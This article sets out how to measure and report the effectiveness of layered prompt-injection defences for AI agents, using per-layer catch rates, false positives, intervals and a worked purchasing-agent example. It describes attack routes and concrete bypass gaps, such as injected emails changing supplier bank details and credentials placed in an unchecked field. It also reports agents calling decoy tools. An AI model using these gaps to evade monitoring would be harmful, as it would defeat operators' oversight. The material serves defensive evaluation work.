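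Testers should also report an interval for each rate. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which remains informative when the rate is close to zero:

(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) ÷ (1 + z²/N)

In this formula, p̂ is the measured rate, N is the number of attacks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If no attack succeeds, the upper limit simplifies to z² ÷ (N + z²). This limit is 8.2% for 43 attacks and drops below 1% at 381 attacks.

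These formulas assume independent trials. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) points out that when a model's output is deterministic, sending it the same request again replays the first trial. When the output varies, as it did in Han's experiments, repetition measures how consistently the model handles one attack, not how it would handle different attacks. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions of each case and ρ is the correlation between those repetitions. Han's 300 runs on each front end were 15 cases repeated 20 times each. If ρ were 0.5, those runs would provide about as much information as 29 independent runs.

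The sample for testing a single layer includes only the attacks that reach it. Suppose earlier layers stop 80% of attacks, and testers want to know whether a new egress filter has reduced the share that gets past it from 60% to 35%. They need 62 attacks to reach the filter in each condition, so they have to start with 310 per condition. Running the earlier layers in observe-only mode reduces that starting number.

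## What a per-layer report should contain

AgentShield, which combines decoy tools, fake credentials and an allowlist, has two very different detection rates in the same test, depending on which attacks the testers count. Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks against each of four models.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, as a share of all attempts | 35.6% | 36.5% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
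| Alarms on successful attacks | 117 of 129 (90.7%) | 125 of 125 (100%) | too few to estimate | too few to estimate |
| Alarms in normal use | 0 of 485 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The top row includes the many attacks that the models refused, so a buyer who saw only that row might reject a control that catches nearly all the attacks that the models did not refuse. A buyer who saw only the second row would not know how few attacks the result depends on.

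Even with both rows, some counts conflict. The same paper reports an undefended ASR of 0.0% for GPT-5-mini, which is inconsistent with 125 successful attacks. If the 125 include runs in which the agent only called a decoy tool, a high detection rate is partly true by definition. The per-layer counts also conflict. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield raised an alarm in about 182 runs, but the decoy tools account for 15 and the allowlist for 120. That leaves at least 47 for the fake credentials, which Rassul and Rashid say did not trigger in their standard tests.

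The result for normal use also needs its denominator. The 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each. If the runs are independent, the upper limit of the false-positive rate is 0.79%, but if repeating a task always gives the same result, the limit is 3.8%. Reporting the counts behind each rate lets readers find problems like these.

### Fields for the whole system

A per-layer report still begins with the complete system, because a layer's results apply only to the configuration and attacks in the test.

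| Field | What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker controls, knows and wants | Applying the result to attackers outside the test |
| Configuration | Versions and settings of the model, prompts, tools and controls | Describing a system other than the one that ran |
| Attack set | Source, number of distinct cases, fixed or adaptive | Counting copies of one attack as separate evidence |
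| Attempt budget | Attempts per case and the feedback the attacker receives | Comparing one attempt with a hundred |
| ASR | Successes, denominator and definition of success | Comparing rates for different events |
| Severity | The worst effect of each successful attack | Treating a harmless email and a theft as equal |
| Utility without attack | Legitimate tasks completed | Rewarding an agent that refuses everything |
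| Utility under attack | User tasks completed safely during attacks | Mistaking a paralysed agent for a protected one |

Developers can get even their own system's configuration wrong. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, their own defence for a common standard that connects agents to tools. They found that the rule engine they had tested alone differed from the one in the full system. Without the optional review stage, CASCADE's blocking threshold stopped 24 of the first 48 requests and none of the next 4,952. The released code also contained four possible values for the threshold that sends a request to a person.

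Shaw's test software guards against such mistakes by saving the code version, the package versions and a hash of the attack set with every run. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also ask for hashes of prompts and policies, a list of tools and the random seeds. Operators cannot hash the weights of a closed model, so Chu proposes that its provider issue a certificate linking the model's name to a specific version.

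The report should state how many distinct cases the attack set contains, because testers often enlarge the set with templates. CASCADE's set of 5,000 texts amounted to at most 1,286 independent cases. In that set, 65.6% of the texts consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four wrappers appeared only around malicious texts, and one appeared only around benign texts. A rule that matched only the wrapper caught 72.8% of the attacks with no false positives, while the stand-alone rule engine, which has 93 patterns, caught 61.1%.

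A short test can make a defence look better than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one prompt-based defence had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. The severity of its worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on the paper's scale.

The definition of a successful attack can matter even more. Shahriar and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark of web agents, where the attack success rate was up to 85.7% at an intermediate stage and 16.7% for the attacker's final goal. They recommend reporting the final rate alongside any intermediate one.

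### Fields for each layer and each pair

| Field | What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Position and inputs | Where the layer acts and what information it receives | Expecting it to judge facts it does not have |
| Harms outside its reach | Attacks it cannot stop even when it works correctly | Reading a perfect score as complete protection |
| Attacks reached and stopped | Two counts from a run with every control on | Crediting the layer for attacks that never arrived |
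| Conditional catch rate | Attacks stopped ÷ attacks reached, with an interval | Undervaluing a late layer because it stops few attacks |
| Standalone catch rate | The layer's verdicts on all test attacks, with an interval | Mistaking a change in an earlier layer for a change in this one |
| Attacks only it caught | Attacks that every other layer would have missed | Paying twice for the same protection |
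| False positives | Legitimate items blocked, and those referred to a person | Accepting a layer that flags everything |
| Delay | Median and 95th percentile | Hiding a slow minority behind a fast average |
| ASR with the layer removed | The whole test without this layer | Confusing a busy layer with a necessary one |
| Joint misses for each pair | Attacks that both layers miss, on identical inputs | Multiplying miss rates as if failures were independent |

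A per-layer report should have a separate field for the attacks a layer covers, as AgentShield illustrates. An attacker who gets the agent to email confidential data to an approved contact uses a real tool and a permitted address, which triggers none of AgentShield's three traps. A perfect score on other attacks would not reveal this gap.

A report that omits false-positive rates can make a useless detector look perfect. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, tested nine detectors on four tasks. Two of the detectors, KAD and DistilBERT, missed no attacks but flagged every benign document.

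The report should also describe the legitimate content in the test. Rassul and Rashid found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 2.1% of benign prompts in English, 75.0% in Arabic and 97.5% in Kurdish. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes false refusals to superficial cues, such as particular words, topics or the position of an instruction. A test set without those cues would miss these refusals.

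Some controls do more than allow or block requests. CASCADE can also refer a request to a person, and its scores depend on how testers count those referrals.

| CASCADE without its review stage | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting referrals and blocks | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Counting blocks only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

Neither row shows that CASCADE referred 68.5% of all requests to a person. A report should therefore give separate counts of the requests the control allowed, referred and blocked.

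An optional stage in CASCADE uses a local LLM to review uncertain requests. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, of which 1,443 were correct, and reduced the share of requests awaiting human review to 38.6%. The top row is unaffected because referrals and blocks both count as catches there. With the stage on, the median delay was 34 milliseconds, but the third of requests that reached the LLM took about 2.5 seconds each, and throughput fell from 83.6 requests per second to 1.2.

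### A completed report for an invented agent

For example, a purchasing agent might read emails and supplier documents, update supplier records, write reports and send messages. A detector screens incoming content and stops the task if it finds an injection. A tool policy checks each call the model proposes, and an egress filter checks the destination of each outgoing request.

Testers run 1,000 attacks with every control on, then repeat them in an isolated copy of the system with the three controls in observe-only mode. In the second run, the model obeys 400 of the attacks. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume that the agent makes the same choices in both runs and never retries after a block.

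| System field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can write to emails and supplier documents, knows the tools but not the controls, and wants money, data or false records |
| Configuration | Versions and hashes of the model, prompts, tools and rules; detector threshold 0.5 |
| Attack set | 1,000 distinct pairs of user task and attacker goal, with fixed wording |
| Attempt budget | One attempt per pair, without feedback |
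| ASR | 20 of 1,000, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.3–3.1%) |
| Severity | 12 reversible (false figures in draft reports), 8 irreversible (confidential data sent to permitted addresses) |
| Utility without attack | 400 of 500 tasks, or 80.0%; 450 (90.0%) without the three controls |
| Utility under attack | 310 of 1,000 runs, or 31.0% |

Utility under attack is low because the detector stops the whole task. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the company's work could therefore do so by triggering the detector. For this reason, Shaw recommends measuring utility on attacked tasks.

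The model appears as a layer in the next table because its refusals also stop attacks. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Layer field | Detector | Model | Tool policy | Egress filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Before the model | After the detector | Before a tool runs | Before a request leaves |
| Inputs | Incoming text | The whole context | Tool name and arguments | Destination |
| Harms outside its reach | Attacks worded as ordinary business | Instructions that appear to come from the user | False or harmful content in a permitted call | Harm inside the company or through permitted addresses |
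| Attacks reached | 1,000 | 380 | 145 | 68 |
| Attacks stopped | 620 | 235 | 65 | 60 |
| Conditional catch rate | 62.0% (59.0–65.0%) | 61.8% (56.9–66.6%) | 44.8% (37.0–53.0%) | 88.2% (78.5–93.9%) |
| Standalone catch rate | 62.0% (59.0–65.0%) | 60.0% (56.9–63.0%) | 15.5% (13.4–17.9%) | 25.0% (22.4–27.8%) |
| Catches among the 400 obeyed attacks | 255 | – | 155 | 250 |
| Attacks only it caught | 15 | – | 55 | 60 |
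| False positives in 500 tasks | 40, or 8.0% (5.9–10.7%) | 6, or 1.2% (0.6–2.6%) | 12, or 2.4% (1.4–4.1%) | 5, or 1.0% (0.4–2.3%) |
| Delay, median and 95th percentile | 60 and 400 ms | – | 2 and 5 ms | 4 and 10 ms |
| ASR with it removed | 3.5% | – | 7.5% | 8.0% |

Eighty attacks get past the tool policy. Twelve of them create no outgoing traffic, so 68 reach the filter. It stops 60, and the other 8 succeed, as do the 12 that bypassed it. The filter's catch rate, like AgentShield's, depends on the denominator. It is 25.0% of all attacks, 62.5% of obeyed attacks and 88.2% of attacks that reach the filter.

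Some entries for the model are blank because testers cannot remove it, so they cannot tell whether the tool policy and the filter would have stopped the attacks the model refused.

The pairs cover the 400 attacks that the agent obeyed, for which all three controls have a result. An attack that bypasses the filter counts as a miss.

| Pair | Attacks both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
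| Detector and tool policy | 80 | 89 |
| Detector and egress filter | 75 | 54 |
| Tool policy and egress filter | 35 | 92 |

The tool policy and the filter complement each other well, but the detector and the filter miss more of the same attacks than they would if their misses were independent.

Readers can use these counts to check the rest of the report. When one of the three controls is removed, an attack succeeds only if the other two both miss it, so the 80, 75 and 35 joint misses match the ASRs of 8.0%, 7.5% and 3.5%. In a real test the match would be looser, because agents retry and their choices vary, but a large gap would suggest an error or an interaction between layers.

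### A decision the ASR would have got wrong

Suppose the company wants to recover some of the legitimate tasks its controls block, and its policy allows an ASR of up to 5%. The detector is the obvious candidate for removal because it flags 40 of the 50 lost tasks. Seven of those 40 would still fail without it because the tool policy also flags them. Switching the detector off raises utility from 80.0% to 86.6%, and the ASR rises only to 3.5%. Based on these totals, the company should remove the detector.

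The per-layer report leads to a different decision. In all 15 attacks that only the detector caught, an email told the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The tool policy permits such changes because they are part of the agent's job, and the filter cannot stop the later payment because it goes through the company's own bank. Without the detector, irreversible successes would rise from 8 to 23.

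A better option is to let the detector block only tasks that can change bank details, and keep it in observe-only mode elsewhere. Of the 33 tasks that only the detector stopped, 25 had no access to the tool for changing those details. Recovering these 25 would raise utility to 85.0% and leave the ASR at 2.0%.

This option makes the company more dependent on its allowlist. The detector and the filter currently both catch another 150 data-theft attacks that the tool policy misses. If the detector only observed those tasks, the number of attacks that the filter alone stops could rise from 60 to 210. The company would then have to check its allowlist more carefully, and it could not have learned this from the unchanged ASR.

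### What papers, system cards and guidance report now

Most research papers fill in only a few of these fields. Of the 86 papers on threats that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, 66 gave an ASR or similar score as their main result. Only 19 of those also measured utility under the same attack, and 14 reported how many tokens or how much time the attack used. Of 92 papers on defences, 18 reported security, utility, token use and delay together, while 36 discussed overhead only in general terms.

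Chu surveyed published evaluations and found that most omit false positives. Chu notes that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. Chu gives no count of the omissions, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined six rival defences and found that only three had a usable false-positive rate.

Papers also report different metrics for different types of defence. *LongPIBench* gives false positive and miss rates for detectors but only an attack success rate for defences that try to stop injections from working, so readers cannot compare how the two types affect benign inputs. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports both error rates for both types. On its hardest tests, defences that rely on prompt templates wrongly blocked 83% to 90% of benign inputs.

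*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its layered defence had a false-positive rate of 5.7% and that the system retained 94.3% of its task performance. However, it measured performance on question-answering and general language tests, so the second figure is weak evidence of whether an agent could still complete work with tools.

System cards, the documents that AI companies publish with new models, are more detailed about attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by setting, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

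For the later Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's card also reports the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. VentureBeat says OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. That card uses a robustness score in which higher is better, so readers cannot directly compare it with Anthropic's success rates.

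Comparing results with and without safeguards fills in the removal field for a group of controls, but not for each control. Anthropic's browser tests show that even the group's contribution can depend on the model. The old safeguards made little difference on Claude Opus 4.5 but reduced successful attacks by about 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improved safeguards were similarly effective on all four models tested.

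According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent trials, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.9%. An operator using the same model with different safeguards would also need to know how many attacks the model itself resisted.

Researchers recommend including more than current reports do. Chu asks for false-positive rates and for tests against both fixed and adaptive attackers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend reporting the worst result over repeated attempts, having people check 10% to 20% of automated verdicts, and measuring how long it takes to contain an incident. They also suggest blocking a new version if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack.

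Official guidance appears to require much less. According to Chu, the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has no measurement procedures specific to agents. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation, but Chu notes that it does not list agents as a high-risk category or address attacks through tool outputs. Chu concludes that neither document requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions. CAISI's advice to report each attacker goal separately fills an important gap, but it covers the attack success rate of the whole system, not of each layer.

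### Cost

A developer who ran every test separately would need 5,000 attack runs for the purchasing agent: 1,000 with every control on, 1,000 in observe-only mode and 1,000 with each of the three controls removed in turn. Measuring only the attack success rate (ASR) takes 1,000 runs, and a small company might reasonably prefer to use the other 4,000 for stronger attacks.

Good logs reduce the number of runs needed. In the purchasing example, the developer could work out the removal results from the observe-only verdicts, then confirm them with a few hundred runs instead of 3,000. Shaw corrected two of the benchmark's scoring errors from saved records without running the agent again. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that developers already have the data to report how many requests a control allowed, referred and blocked.

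This argument assumes complete logs. Chu cites a study in which every agent framework lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace what caused an action. Companies using such frameworks would have to improve their logging first, though they would need better logs to investigate a real attack anyway. They could reserve the full report for major changes and run fewer tests on routine updates.

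### Help to attackers

An attacker can use a list of the harms each layer cannot prevent to decide what to attack. Someone who knew that the purchasing agent's tool policy permits changes to bank details could ignore data theft and work only on getting past the detector. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to keep parts of a report private.

Evidence is mixed on how much attackers gain from knowing about a defense. Rassul and Rashid wrote attacks for someone who knew all about AgentShield's traps. No successful attack evaded detection on the two commercial models, but GPT-5-mini refused every attack and so provided no test of the traps. Telling agents that a particular tool was a trap did not reliably stop them from using it, and they called the fake tools 87 times across all the models. Tests by Ma and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues also gave conflicting results on how much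 an attacker gains from seeing a detector's scores.

Publishing specific flaws is more dangerous than publishing detection rates. Seven successful attacks evaded AgentShield on the two open models through two gaps. Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, which defeated an exact comparison, and DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials in a password field that AgentShield did not check. An attacker could use either detail immediately, but would learn much less from knowing that AgentShield detected 22 of 24 successful attacks on DeepSeek-V3.

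A company could publish a shorter version of the report and give auditors the full one. The public version would contain the counts, rates, intervals and broad types of harm for each layer. Auditors would also get the allowlists, thresholds, missed attacks and complete logs. Customers need the public version to describe each layer's broad limits because they may have to add a control of their own, such as a phone call to confirm new bank details.

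Under this arrangement, a company could leave unflattering results out of the public version. Requiring the same fields in both versions would make omissions visible, and auditors could confirm that the counts match. A company could withhold an entry until it fixes a serious flaw, but it should mark the entry as withheld instead of deleting the field.

### False precision

The dozens of numbers in the purchasing report, many given to a tenth of a percentage point, depend on which 1,000 attacks somebody chose. If half of those attacks had involved bank details, the detector would have seemed much more important. The report's intervals do not account for this choice. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge a similar limit in their own intervals, which account for sampling error but not for the difference between test texts and real traffic.

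An ASR depends just as much on the choice of attacks. Separate fields at least show which results rest on little data. For example, the filter's conditional catch rate of 88.2% comes from 68 attacks, and its interval is more than 15 points wide. Where data is too scarce, a report can leave the field empty, as Rassul and Rashid did for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 instead of calculating a detection rate from a few successful attacks.

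Rules based on the report also have to match the amount of data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest about 100 trials for each type of attack, but reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 trials of each version. With only 100, their two-point limit would often block a safe update or let a harmful one through. A developer who cannot run that many trials could test both versions with the same attacks and examine any whose outcome changed.
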